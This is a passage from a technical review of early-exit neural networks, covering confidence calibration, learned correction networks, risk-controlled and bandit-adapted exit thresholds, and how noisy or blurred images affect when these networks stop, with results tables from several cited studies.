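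The early-exit failure prediction (EEFP) score measures how well an exit's confidence separates the two cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen input with target 1 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen input with target 0:

$$\mathrm{EEFP}_m = P\bigl(c_m(x) > c_m(x') \mid t_m(x)=1,\ t_m(x')=0\bigr)$$

Here $c_m$ is the confidence at exit $m$. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose that exit 1 is right on the sharp cat photograph, only exit 2 is right on the slightly blurred one, and neither is right on the heavily blurred one. The network should stop on the sharp photograph (confidence 0.95) and the heavily blurred one (0.30), and continue on the slightly blurred one (0.55). Only one of the two photographs where it should stop has higher confidence than the one where it should continue, so the score is 0.5 despite the perfect calibration.

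To raise the score, Kubaty and colleagues add a small correction network to each exit and freeze everything else. The correction network takes the five largest class probabilities from that exit and from every earlier one, passes them through a hidden layer of 128 units, and learns to predict the target. Its output replaces confidence in the threshold rule. The exits still return the same classes, and total computation rises by about 0.001%.

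The target ignores the extra computation that later exits need, so a right answer at the last exit counts as much as one at the next exit. It also assumes that a network that continues past a wrong answer will stop at a later exit that is right. The network may instead stop at another wrong answer, either before it reaches the right one or after it passes it. Since corruption makes exits less consistent, the target probably overstates the value of continuing on corrupted images.

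### Accuracy for the same computation

Kubaty and colleagues tested each network unmodified, with a temperature fitted to each exit, and with the correction network. The middle columns give accuracy when the average computation is 25, 50 or 75% of the full network's. Calibration error and EEFP score are averages over the exits.

| Network and dataset | Version | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE | EEFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
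| MSDNet, CIFAR-100 | Unmodified | 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 21% | 0.82 |
| | Calibrated | 71.9% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 2% | 0.83 |
| | Corrected | 73.3% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 15% | 0.86 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Unmodified | 39.7% | 71.0% | 80.2% | 16% | 0.81 |
| | Calibrated | 39.4% | 72.0% | 80.3% | 2% | 0.82 |
| | Corrected | 40.2% | 72.5% | 80.4% | 15% | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ImageNet | Unmodified | 34.0% | 62.2% | 76.9% | 18% | 0.74 |
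| | Calibrated | 33.7% | 63.0% | 77.5% | 2% | 0.76 |
| | Corrected | 34.5% | 63.5% | 77.6% | 15% | 0.76 |

The corrected version was the most accurate in every column, although its calibration error was far higher than the calibrated version's. Part of that error is by design, since the correction network should give a high score to a hopeless image as well as to a right answer. The corrected version's advantage over the calibrated one was largest for MSDNet at 25% computation, at 1.4 percentage points, and almost disappeared at 75%. Calibration also helped in most cases, which suggests that it is insufficient rather than irrelevant. The EEFP score is also an imperfect guide, since it was the same for the calibrated and corrected versions of EfficientNet-B2, whose accuracy differed by up to 0.8 points.

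A correction network has many more parameters than a single temperature, which might explain its success. To check, Kubaty and colleagues trained the same small network to predict only whether the current answer was right. This is the ordinary aim of calibration. The results for a 34-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet were:

| Version | 25% | 50% | 75% | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 48.9% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 2% |
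| Small network, trained on correctness | 49.1% | 63.5% | 66.6% | 1% |
| Small network, trained on the stopping target | 50.7% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 26% |

At 25% computation, the new target accounts for nearly all of the gain over temperature scaling. At 75%, about two thirds of the gain comes from using a more flexible network, regardless of its target. The new target matters most when computation is scarce, presumably because more layers then remain to waste on images the network can't classify correctly at any exit.

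The choice of inputs also mattered. When the small network received only the largest probability from each exit, both targets gave nearly the same accuracy, and neither beat temperature scaling at 25% and 50% computation. Confidence alone, even from several exits in a row, apparently contains little information about whether later exits will do better, so that information has to come from the other class probabilities.

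### Deliberately miscalibrated exits

Kubaty and colleagues also deliberately miscalibrated a calibrated MSDNet. They multiplied each exit's temperature by 0.3 to make the network overconfident, and by 3 to make it underconfident. On CIFAR-100, the overconfident version was more accurate than the calibrated one for the same computation. Overconfident versions of networks calibrated with the methods of Meronen and colleagues (the Laplace approximation, alone or combined with averaging across exits) also did slightly better than the calibrated networks.

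Overconfidence itself is probably not the reason, because changing the temperature also changes which images have the highest confidence. Kubaty and colleagues show this with invented probabilities for four classes.

| Class probabilities | Confidence | At temperature 0.3 | At temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

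The first image has higher confidence before scaling, but its top two classes are almost tied. A low temperature gives more weight to the gap between the top two classes, so the second image has higher confidence after scaling. If that gap is a better sign of when to stop, the overconfident network will make better exit decisions.

A further experiment separates the two effects. In place of a temperature, Kubaty and colleagues used a function that changes confidence values but keeps their order:

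$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{K} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr)\left(\frac{c - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha = 10$ the network became heavily underconfident, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ heavily overconfident. Calibration error rose sharply both times, but accuracy for the same computation stayed practically the same.

This result follows almost automatically from the set-up. Kubaty and colleagues chose new thresholds for each version so that a fixed share of validation images would leave at each exit. If the order of the images is unchanged, the same images leave at the same exits. Calibration error is therefore of little use for judging a network whose thresholds engineers refit after every change. It matters more when the threshold stays fixed, as in Pacheco and colleagues' experiments, where the threshold was also the target accuracy.

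### The cost of futile inputs

Image corruption strengthens the case against calibration because it makes futile inputs, which no exit classifies correctly, much more common. A well-calibrated network would have low confidence on most of these inputs at every exit, so it would run them through every layer and still misclassify them.

The oracle that Mehra and colleagues used does the same, so its figures for the 56-layer ResNet give a rough idea of the wasted computation. The last column below shows those figures recalculated as if these inputs had left at the first exit, after about 15% of the full computation.

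| Test images | Futile inputs | Oracle's computation | With futile inputs leaving at exit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 26% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 19.9% | 44% | 27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 45% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 39.7% | 62% | 29% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns. On CIFAR-100-C, immediately recognising the images that no exit classifies correctly would cut the oracle's computation by more than half, to slightly below the figure for clean images. The true number of unsolvable images is probably higher than the count, since a lucky guess at any exit makes an image count as solvable.

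An overconfident network mistakenly stops early on many futile inputs, but this does not reduce accuracy because no later exit would classify them correctly. Restoring calibration would lower the network's confidence and make it use more computation on these inputs. It would improve accuracy only on images that a later exit can classify correctly.

If the network stops early on an image that its later layers would also get wrong, the user still receives a wrong answer. The correction network's score can't be used to identify these errors, because a high score can mean either that the answer is right or that further computation wouldn't correct it. In a medical or industrial system, where a wrong answer may do more harm than a slow one, engineers would need a separate estimate of whether the answer is right.

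*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) separates the two cases in cascades of language models. Each model except the last has two confidence thresholds. It answers above the higher one, passes the question on between them, and declines to answer below the lower one. Compared with cascades in which only the last model could decline, average cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the rate of declined questions rose by 4.1%. The approach works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. But the results varied widely, with a combined measure of errors, cost and declined questions improving by 24% for one cascade on one task and getting 12% worse for another.

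Two thresholds would also solve the example of the three cat photographs. If confidence is calibrated, continuing only when it is between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the right decision for each photograph. The problem may therefore come partly from assuming that low confidence always means "continue", rather than from calibration. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the small network that received only the largest probabilities could have learned such a rule, and it gained little. Very low confidence seems to be a weaker sign of a hopeless input there than in Zellinger and colleagues' language models.

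### The correction network under shift

A supporter of calibration can reply that the correction network depends on clean data just as temperature scaling does. Kubaty and colleagues fitted both on the same held-out images, which they left unaltered to match the test data as closely as possible. The correction network therefore learns which class probabilities go with futile inputs under ordinary conditions. It may also be fitted on few futile inputs, since 5,000 held-out images would include fewer than 200 at the rate Mehra and colleagues reported for clean CIFAR-10.

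Corruption could cause the correction network to make errors by either lowering or raising the exits' confidence. If fog lowers the first exit's confidence in images that later exits would classify correctly, these may resemble clean images that later exits also get wrong, and the classifier would stop too soon. If noise makes every exit so far confidently classify a dog as a cat, the correction network receives the same probabilities as for a real cat and gives the same score. Learned rules can also overfit. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' specialist tests, a rule with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training images but not on new ones.

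Kubaty and colleagues report one test under distribution shift, in an appendix. They trained a 34-layer ResNet with early exits on the photographs in DomainNet, a dataset that shows the same classes in six visual styles, and tested it on all six. The accuracies below were measured at 50% of the full computation.

| Test images | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, calibrated | Accuracy, corrected | ECE, unmodified | ECE, calibrated | EEFP, calibrated | EEFP, corrected |
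|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.3% | 76.9% | 77.5% | 21% | 2% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Clip art | 28.9% | 29.4% | 30.3% | 4% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Infographics | 10.7% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 11% | 31% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Paintings | 26.8% | 26.7% | 27.6% | 4% | 20% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Quick drawings | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 16% | 34% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Sketches | 17.3% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 4% | 23% | 0.59 | 0.62 |

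The corrected network was more accurate than the calibrated one in 10 of 15 comparisons, which covered five unfamiliar styles at three levels of computation. Its largest lead was 1.1 points, on clip art at 25% computation, and it was less accurate at all three levels on infographics. The correction kept a small advantage under a severe shift, contrary to the fear that it would fail badly on data unlike its training data.

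In the same test, temperature scaling raised ECE on the unfamiliar styles by a factor of between two and six, according to the paper's figures, although its text says ECE fell. The unmodified network was probably underconfident on photographs because its training included blended images, which tend to lower confidence. The fitted temperature would then have raised its confidence, making it overconfident on styles it could hardly classify. Yet the temperature-scaled version was slightly more accurate than the unmodified one in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Calibration got worse while the stopping decisions mostly got better, as Kubaty and colleagues' argument allows.

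However, both methods' EEFP scores fell from about 0.85 on photographs to between 0.54 and 0.66 on the other styles, not far above the 0.5 of random stopping. Drawings and paintings also differ from photographs in other ways than noisy or blurred images do, and no one appears to have tested the correction network on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. Because the comparison holds average computation equal, it doesn't show whether thresholds chosen on photographs would have kept the network within its budget on sketches, or how many sketches it would have stopped on too soon.

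## The view that exit thresholds must adapt in deployment

Kubaty and colleagues compared networks at equal computation, which leaves out the problem of choosing a threshold before the images arrive. Engineers usually choose it on clean validation data. Bajpai and Hanawal argue in *Beyond Greedy Exits* that such a threshold is unreliable because real conditions often differ from the validation data. Exiting at a confidence of 0.8 may be safe on clear images but not on very noisy ones. If the fixed threshold is the main fault, a network with imperfect confidence could still exit reliably, provided its threshold changed with the conditions.

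### Choosing a fixed threshold with risk control

Risk control is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that keeps a measured harm below a set limit. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, applied it to early exits in image classification. They define the harm, or risk, by comparison with the last exit:

$$R(\tau) = E\bigl[\ell(\hat{y}_\tau(x), y) - \ell(\hat{y}_L(x), y)\bigr]$$

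Here $\hat{y}_\tau(x)$ is the answer the network returns at threshold $\tau$, $\hat{y}_L(x)$ is the last exit's answer and $y$ is the true label. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so $R(\tau)$ is how much early exits raise the error rate. It can be negative because an early exit is sometimes right where the last one is wrong.

The engineer sets a limit $\epsilon$, say 5%, and estimates the risk at each threshold from $n$ labelled calibration images. The lowest threshold with an estimate $\hat{R}(\tau)$ below the limit would save the most computation, but it could break the limit on new images if the calibration images happened to be easy. A small correction allows for this. The engineer takes the lowest threshold for which

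$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, here 1. With 100 images and a limit of 5%, early exits may cause four extra errors on the calibration set instead of five. This keeps the risk below the limit on average over many possible calibration sets.

A stricter version computes an upper bound for each threshold, which the true risk exceeds with a probability of at most $\delta$. The engineer then picks the lowest threshold at which the bound is below $\epsilon$, both there and at every higher threshold. The chosen threshold $\hat{\tau}$ satisfies

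$$P\bigl(R(\hat{\tau}) \le \epsilon\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, at least nine calibration sets in ten lead to a threshold that respects the limit.

Jazbec and colleagues tested four early-exit networks on ImageNet with only 100 calibration images, and the risk stayed within the limit for all four. At a limit of 5%, the networks ran 61% fewer layers on average with the first version and 46% fewer with the stricter one. A tight limit can rule out early exits. In a test on labelling each pixel of street scenes, the network saved no computation under a 1% limit on a loss that also scores the class probabilities.

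The method assumes that raising the threshold never raises the risk. Jazbec and colleagues derive this from a milder condition, that each exit is on average at least as accurate as the one before it, but that condition does not guarantee it. Suppose that, out of 100 images, exit 1 is right only on the 40 where it is confident, and the last exit is right only on the other 60. The last exit is more accurate, but raising the threshold until every image reaches it lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 60%. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* reports that the risk often did not fall steadily in its language models, and it uses a procedure that does not need the assumption.

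### How the guarantee lapses

The guarantee also requires the calibration images and the deployment images to come from the same distribution. In the hypothetical example below, an engineer chooses a threshold on 1,000 clean images with a limit of 5%, and the network then processes 1,000 noisy and 1,000 foggy images. The middle columns include only images on which the network exited early.

| Images | Stopped early | Only the last exit is right | Only the early exit is right | Extra errors |
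|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 45 | 5 | 40 (4%) |
| Noisy | 600 | 130 | 10 | 120 (12%) |
| Foggy | 200 | 12 | 2 | 10 (1%) |

The risk is more than twice the limit on noisy images. It is well below the limit on foggy ones, but the network runs most of them through its final layer when a lower threshold might have been safe. Adding more clean images to the calibration set would not help, because it would only make the estimate of 4% more precise.

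A network can stay within the risk limit and still often be wrong. If corruption cuts the last exit's accuracy to 60%, a limit of 5% still allows the network's accuracy to fall to 55%.

Jazbec and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work, but one variant of their method offers a partial fix. It uses the last exit's prediction in place of the true label, so it needs no labelled images. An engineer could run a sample of foggy images through every exit and refit the threshold on them. This would limit how often early exits' predictions differ from the last exit's in fog, but not how often both predictions are wrong.

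A more recent method, *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026), instead limits the error rate among accepted answers, using a separate threshold for each exit. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a limit of 5%, the observed error rate was 4.8%, compared with 6.8% for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9. The network also used 59% of its full depth, compared with 72% for the fixed threshold.

These results are for clean images. On CIFAR-10-C at the middle severity, Khazem reports an error of 30.2% at the first exit and 20.9% at the last, slightly better than an ordinary early-exit network. Khazem does not report whether the 5% limit held there. Khazem argues that corruption lowers confidence and so sends images to deeper exits, but that would protect the limit only for corruptions that lower confidence on wrong answers. Khazem also calibrates each exit on all the calibration images, not just those that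 earlier exits pass on, so the limit is not fully guaranteed even on clean data.

### Thresholds on measured accuracy

Another approach replaces the confidence threshold with an accuracy threshold. In *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues sort held-out images into 50 bins by confidence at each exit and record the accuracy in each bin. In use, the network looks up the bin for its current confidence and stops if the recorded accuracy meets a target. For example, if answers with 0.9 confidence at exit 2 were right only 75% of the time and the target were 80%, the network would pass such images to the next exit.

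The same target can be used at every exit, even if the exits' confidence scores mean different things. The table of accuracies also corrects errors that a single temperature cannot, such as overconfidence at one confidence level and underconfidence at another. Its precision is limited because the 5,000 images held out from CIFAR-100 give only about 100 per bin. With that many images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. A smoothed version of the method averages each image's result with those of the 150 images nearest to it in confidence.

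With a target accuracy of 73% on CIFAR-100, the smoothed version reached 74.0% on a large MSDNet, while an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.73 reached 72.7%. Only the smoothed version met the target, but it ran an average of 3.0 of the 8 layers, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary threshold, so the result does not show that it is more accurate for the same computation.

Mofakhami and colleagues state that their method "does not handle out-of-distribution data well". If corrupted inputs make answers at 0.9 confidence less accurate, the table still lists the old accuracy. They suggest refreshing the table with new data and also letting the network answer "I don't know", which they leave for later study.

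### Learning a threshold without labels

A deployed network rarely receives true labels, so a method that adapts its threshold must measure success without them. Most such methods use a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It tries each option, records the rewards and gradually favours the best one, while occasionally testing the others.

According to *Unsupervised Early Exit in DNNs with Multiple Exits* (2022), the first bandits for early exits used feedback that could depend on true labels. That paper proposes a version that needs none. Bajpai and Hanawal then treated candidate thresholds as the options, in *CEEBERT* (2024), for language tasks and *CAPEEN* (2024) for image captions. In both, the reward for stopping at exit $i$ is

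$$(C_i - C_1) - \mu\,o_i$$

where $C_i$ is the confidence at that exit, $o_i$ the cost of reaching it and $\mu$ the weight of that cost. The reward is therefore the gain in confidence since the first exit, less the price of the extra layers.

In *I-SplitEE*, Bajpai, Jaiswal and Hanawal (2024) tested adaptive methods on a MobileNetV2 with six early exits. They trained it on clean photographs of everyday objects from Caltech-256 and added Gaussian noise to the test images. A device ran the first layers and could send difficult images to a server. I-SplitEE uses a bandit to choose the layer at which the device hands over and keeps the confidence threshold fixed, whereas the earlier AdaEE adapts the threshold at a fixed layer. The table gives the accuracy of the last exit and the percentage points that each method lost relative to it.

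| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last exit, accuracy | 78.5% | 75.2% | 71.6% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Ordinary early exits, fixed threshold | −5.3 | −9.1 | −9.9 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
| AdaEE, adaptive threshold | −3.3 | −4.2 | −4.6 | −5.7 | −5.2 |
| I-SplitEE, adaptive exit | −2.0 | −2.1 | −3.9 | −4.8 | −4.7 |

Noise roughly doubled the accuracy loss from ordinary early exits, from 5.3 to 10.8 points. AdaEE's loss rose by only 1.9 points, and it also reduced resource use more. This is some of the most direct evidence for adapting thresholds on corrupted images, but the methods differ in more than their thresholds. AdaEE and I-SplitEE each check confidence at one exit and otherwise use the last, whereas the ordinary network can stop at any of six, which gives it more chances to stop on a confident mistake under noise. I-SplitEE also did well with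 a fixed threshold, so having fewer exits may explain much of the improvement.

A weakness of basing rewards on raw confidence is that a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 receives the same reward as a right answer with that confidence. If the network is overconfident, the bandit therefore learns to rely on confidence scores that are too high.

### Weighting confidence by reliability

*Beyond Greedy Exits* addresses this weakness with a method called UAT, which multiplies confidence by a learned estimate of its reliability. The estimate comes from a reliability function $g$, a single linear layer that all the exits share. It takes an exit's class probabilities and position, and its output is meant to approximate the chance that the exit's answer is right.

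Bajpai and Hanawal train $g$ together with the network on labelled data. The loss at exit $i$ is

$$L_i = \mathrm{CE}_i\,(1 + g_i) + \max(0,\; c_i - \phi_i)^2$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_i$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $g_i$ the reliability and $\phi_i$ the share of examples with a reliability of at least 0.5. Because $g_i$ multiplies the cross-entropy, high reliability is expensive on examples that the exit gets badly wrong and cheap on those it gets right. That term alone would push reliability to zero everywhere. The squared term prevents this by penalising the network if fewer than a share $c_i$ of the examples count as reliable. After the first round of training, $c_i$ is the share of examples that the exit classifies correctly.

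At each exit, the network multiplies its confidence $C_i$ by the reliability $g_i$ to get a score, $S_i = C_i\,g_i$, and stops if the score reaches the current threshold. For example, the language model BERT wrongly classed the film-review fragment "the under-7 crowd" as positive with an average confidence of 0.91, but the reliability was only 0.05. The resulting score is about 0.05, far too low for the network to stop.

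The score is an exit's confidence multiplied by its reliability. This counts the same doubt twice, so the rule is more cautious and the score is not a probability of being right. If confidence and reliability are both correctly 0.9, the score is 0.81, although nine in ten such answers are right.

The bandit chooses among ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1. The reward for a threshold that leads to an answer at exit $i$ is

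$$r = C_i\,g_i - \lambda i$$

The penalty per layer, $\lambda$, is the tolerated risk divided by the number of layers $L$. Bajpai and Hanawal set the tolerated risk at 0.01, so the total penalty for running the whole network is only 0.01, which is less than the gain from an increase in the score from 0.80 to 0.82.

For input number $t$, the algorithm uses the threshold with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau) + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(\tau)}}$$

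where $Q(\tau)$ is the threshold's average reward so far, $N(\tau)$ the number of times the algorithm has used it and $\gamma$ the weight given to exploration. The square root is a bonus for thresholds with little data. With $\gamma = 1$, after 1,000 inputs a threshold with 10 uses has a bonus of 0.83, and one with 500 uses has a bonus of 0.12. Keeping these records adds only about 1% to the running time.

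### Results on unfamiliar and noisy images

Bajpai and Hanawal report speedups of 1.70 to 2.10 times, with a loss in performance of less than 2%. On text classification with BERT-large, UAT ran 1.85 times as fast as the full model and was slightly more accurate on every task. But the loss exceeded 2% on a task in which a model answers questions about an image in a dialogue, where the score fell from 45.9 to 42.9, or 6.5%.

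Their tests of distribution shift used BLIP-2, a model that writes captions for images. One test used NoCaps, a set of images that includes objects missing from the usual caption training data. The other added Gaussian noise to images from COCO, a standard caption dataset. The scores below are CIDEr scores, which measure agreement with human-written captions. BEEM is an early-exit method that combines evidence from several exits but keeps its threshold fixed.

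| Method | NoCaps, familiar objects | NoCaps, new objects | COCO, noise 0.1 | COCO, noise 0.5 | COCO, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 123.7 | 124.8 | 142.5 | 133.2 | 128.6 |
| UAT | 122.5 | 122.7 | 139.7 | 130.5 | 125.5 |
| Risk control (Jazbec and colleagues) | 121.4 | 120.2 | 134.3 | 126.4 | 116.9 |
| BEEM | 120.2 | 119.6 | 132.0 | 122.3 | 104.5 |

On new objects, UAT lost 2.1 points relative to the full model, and risk control lost 4.6. This shift was mild, since the full model did slightly better on new objects than on familiar ones. Under noise, a harder test, UAT stayed about three points below the full model at every level, while risk control's loss grew to 11.7 points and BEEM's to 24.1. UAT was also faster than risk control throughout, running at 1.70 to 1.81 times the full model's speed, compared with 1.47 to 1.68 for risk control.

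UAT's growing lead over the fixed thresholds is what we would expect if thresholds must adapt, but much of it may come from the reliability function. Bajpai and Hanawal tried different versions of the reward on clean COCO images and scored the captions with BLEU-4, another measure of agreement. The full model scored 44.0. A reward using only confidence and a penalty for depth gave a score of 39.2 at a speedup of 1.79. Multiplying confidence by reliability raised the score to 43.3 at the same speed. BEEM, with its fixed threshold, scored 40.7, so adapting the threshold to raw confidence was no better than a good fixed rule. Separating the two effects would still require an experiment on noisy images that keeps the reliability function but fixes the threshold.

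UAT also has a bound on its average risk, but the proof assumes that $g$ already approximates the probability of a correct answer. On a summarisation task with a 1% limit, measured performance fell by 1.5% with UAT and 4.2% with risk control. The larger loss is hard to reconcile with risk control's guarantee, since nothing indicates a distribution shift in that test. It may reflect a difference in how the two groups applied the method or measured the loss.

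### What a new threshold cannot repair

The network accepts answers whose confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest on. Moving the threshold changes how many answers it accepts but not how they rank by confidence. If an exit is right on 60% of noisy images whether its confidence is 0.7 or 0.95, raising the threshold uses more computation and leaves the error rate among early answers at 40%. Noise brought Mitra and colleagues' cascade closer to this situation by making confidence a much weaker guide to which images to pass on.

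On corrupted images, even the best threshold that Mehra and colleagues tried fell well short of the oracle, and a bandit that chose one of those thresholds for all the images could not have done better. It might have gained something by using a different threshold for each type of corruption, but this cannot be checked from their averages. Still, adapting the threshold is more useful for keeping errors or computation within a limit than for making the network more accurate for the same amount of computation.

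UAT can change the ranking, because its score includes reliability, but $g$ learns from labelled data before deployment and then stays fixed. Its only inputs are the class probabilities and the exit's position. Like Kubaty and colleagues' correction network, it therefore cannot distinguish an image of a cat from a noisy image of a dog that produces the same probabilities. Both images would earn the same reward, so the bandit could not detect the change from them. Bajpai and Hanawal acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of $g$. UAT's good results under Gaussian noise suggest that $g$ remained somewhat useful there, but this is only one of the fifteen main corruption types in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and no one appears to have tested UAT on either benchmark.

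A bandit also needs conditions to stay the same for long enough to learn from them. By Bajpai and Hanawal's worst-case bound, the algorithm chooses a threshold with an average reward $\Delta$ below the best at most about

$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

times in $T$ inputs. For a difference of 0.05 and 10,000 inputs, that is about 29,000 times, so the bound guarantees nothing. Learning is normally much faster than such bounds imply, but old rewards cause a further delay because the algorithm gives all of them equal weight. Suppose a threshold has earned an average of 0.85 on 9,000 clear images and then earns 0.60 in fog. Its average falls to 0.75 only after 6,000 foggy images. Giving recent rewards more weight would shorten the delay, at the price of noisier estimates. Bajpai and Hanawal report each noise level separately and describe no test in which the noise changed partway through.

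*End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) tested gradual change in a neighbouring field, using systems that decide how much of a time series to read before classifying it. As the informative patterns moved later in the series, systems with a separate classifier and stopping rule got worse. Freezing the stopping rule made them unstable, and updating both parts improved stability slightly but not overall performance. A model that learned classification and stopping together performed better. When its accuracy approached chance, it learned to answer early and avoid the penalty for waiting, which is the right decision for futile inputs.

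Adapting without labels can also do harm. In one test with a geographic shift, *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) found that unmonitored adaptation made a model worse in up to 100% of repetitions and raised average risk by up to 2.75 percentage points. The paper proposes a check that keeps the old model unless there is good evidence for the new one.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm that uses unlabelled inputs to estimate whether a model's risk has passed a limit. The alarm needs a confidence cut-off that separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, but the confidence need not be calibrated. Its guarantee against false alarms fails if too many right answers fall below the cut-off. This happened throughout a test on ImageNet-C with the most severe Gaussian noise, in which both the model and the cut-off were kept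 unchanged from clean data. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the failure to the fixed cut-off, which is also the problem that adaptive exits are meant to solve. Checking for this failure in deployment would again require labels.

A few labels from the new conditions may be the most practical remedy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of when a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer, tests this kind of remedy while leaving the model and its score frozen. It also explains that a standard method for estimating shifts in class frequencies without labels fails here because it relies on how often the score passes the existing threshold, which carries little information once nearly every input passes. For early exits, Jazbec and colleagues' experiments suggest that about 100 labelled images could be enough to reset a threshold, as long as the new conditions last until the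 images are labelled.

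## Do corrupted images exit too early or too late?

Two studies seem to conflict on whether to raise or lower the exit threshold for noisy or blurred images. Mehra and colleagues conclude that corruption makes networks stop too soon, which calls for a higher threshold. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto (2021), in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, conclude that it lowers confidence at the early exits, so fewer images stop there and more go on to the later layers, which seems to call for a lower threshold.

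The two conclusions are compatible. An image can exit later than its clean version and still exit before the network reaches the right answer.

### Specialised exits for blurred and noisy images

Pacheco and colleagues split a MobileNetV2 between a local machine and a cloud server. The local machine ran the layers up to the third of three early exits and returned a prediction if any exit reached a confidence of 0.8. Otherwise, it sent its intermediate features to the cloud, which ran the remaining layers. If confidence at the last exit was also below 0.8, the network returned the prediction with the highest confidence from any exit.

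They trained this network on clean photographs from Caltech-256, which has 257 classes, and fitted temperatures to its exits. They then tested it on copies of the test images with five levels of Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, using Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1 to 5 pixels. The noise adds a random number to each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40.

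Corruption reduced the share of images the local machine could classify on its own. To raise that share, Pacheco and colleagues gave every exit, including the last, separate versions for clean, blurred and noisy images. To train the blur version, they froze the backbone and trained only the exits, blurring half the images in each batch by a random amount, and then fitted its temperature on blurred validation images. They made the noise version the same way. All the versions share one backbone, so the device stores a few extra classifiers instead of a whole network for each type of corruption.

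A small separate network chooses the version based on the image's Fourier spectrum, which describes how much fine and coarse detail the image contains. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so the spectrum is a good guide to which is present.

On blurred images, the blur exits were more accurate overall than the ordinary exits at every level of blur, and the noise exits did similarly well on noisy images. Each did poorly on the other type of corruption, and the ordinary exits remained best for clean images. At the third exit, the matching version's accuracy stayed above 80% and hardly changed with the level of corruption, so the threshold of 0.8 also worked as an accuracy target. Few images left at the first exit.

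These tests ran each version separately, without the network that chooses between them, so they assume this network always identifies the corruption correctly. The specialised exits had both new training and a new temperature, and the results don't separate their effects.

The matching exits also settled more images locally, except at the strongest blur. There, the ordinary exits settled more images than the blur exits, but the ordinary network's overall accuracy was much lower, and Pacheco and colleagues conclude that it settled more of them wrongly. A high local share can therefore mean that the early exits recognise the images or that they confidently misclassify them. The ordinary exits didn't necessarily become more confident as the blur increased, because the blur exits may have become more cautious.

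### Exit depth and exit error

"Too early" and "too late" can refer to the average depth at which images exit, to their depth relative to the oracle exit, or to how often the early answers are wrong. If $\pi_m$ is the share of images that leave at exit $m$ and $c_m$ the computation needed to reach it, the average depth, measured in computation, is

$$\sum_m \pi_m c_m$$

Recording where each image exits requires no labels. Pacheco and colleagues measured a coarse version of this, the share of images classified locally. Mehra and colleagues measured underthinking, which requires labels because it depends on whether the network answers before the oracle exit, the first exit that gives the right answer.

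Corruption can raise both the average exit depth and the number of underthought images, because it also moves the oracle exit. For Mehra and colleagues' 56-layer ResNet, the oracle's computation rose from 26% on CIFAR-10 to 44% on CIFAR-10-C, partly because of futile inputs. The table excludes futile inputs and gives the average depth of the first correct exit, recalculated from the published accuracies and computation.

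| Network and dataset | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 23% | 30% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 34% | 38% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 21% | 25% |

The shift is modest but in the same direction in all three cases. It is probably larger for an individual image, because the corrupted column includes only images that some exit still classifies correctly, and these are presumably the easier ones.

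Take an invented photograph of a cat and a network with three exits and a threshold of 0.8.

| Photograph | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Cat, 0.91 | Cat, 0.95 | Cat, 0.98 |
| Noisy | Dog, 0.62 | Dog, 0.84 | Cat, 0.90 |

The clean photograph leaves at exit 1 with the right answer. The noisy one leaves at exit 2 with the wrong answer, "dog", which is later than the clean one but still one exit too early. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would make the noisy photograph leave at exit 1, where the answer is also "dog". Raising the threshold to 0.85 would send it on to exit 3, where the answer is right. So we shouldn't lower the threshold just because corrupted images leave later.

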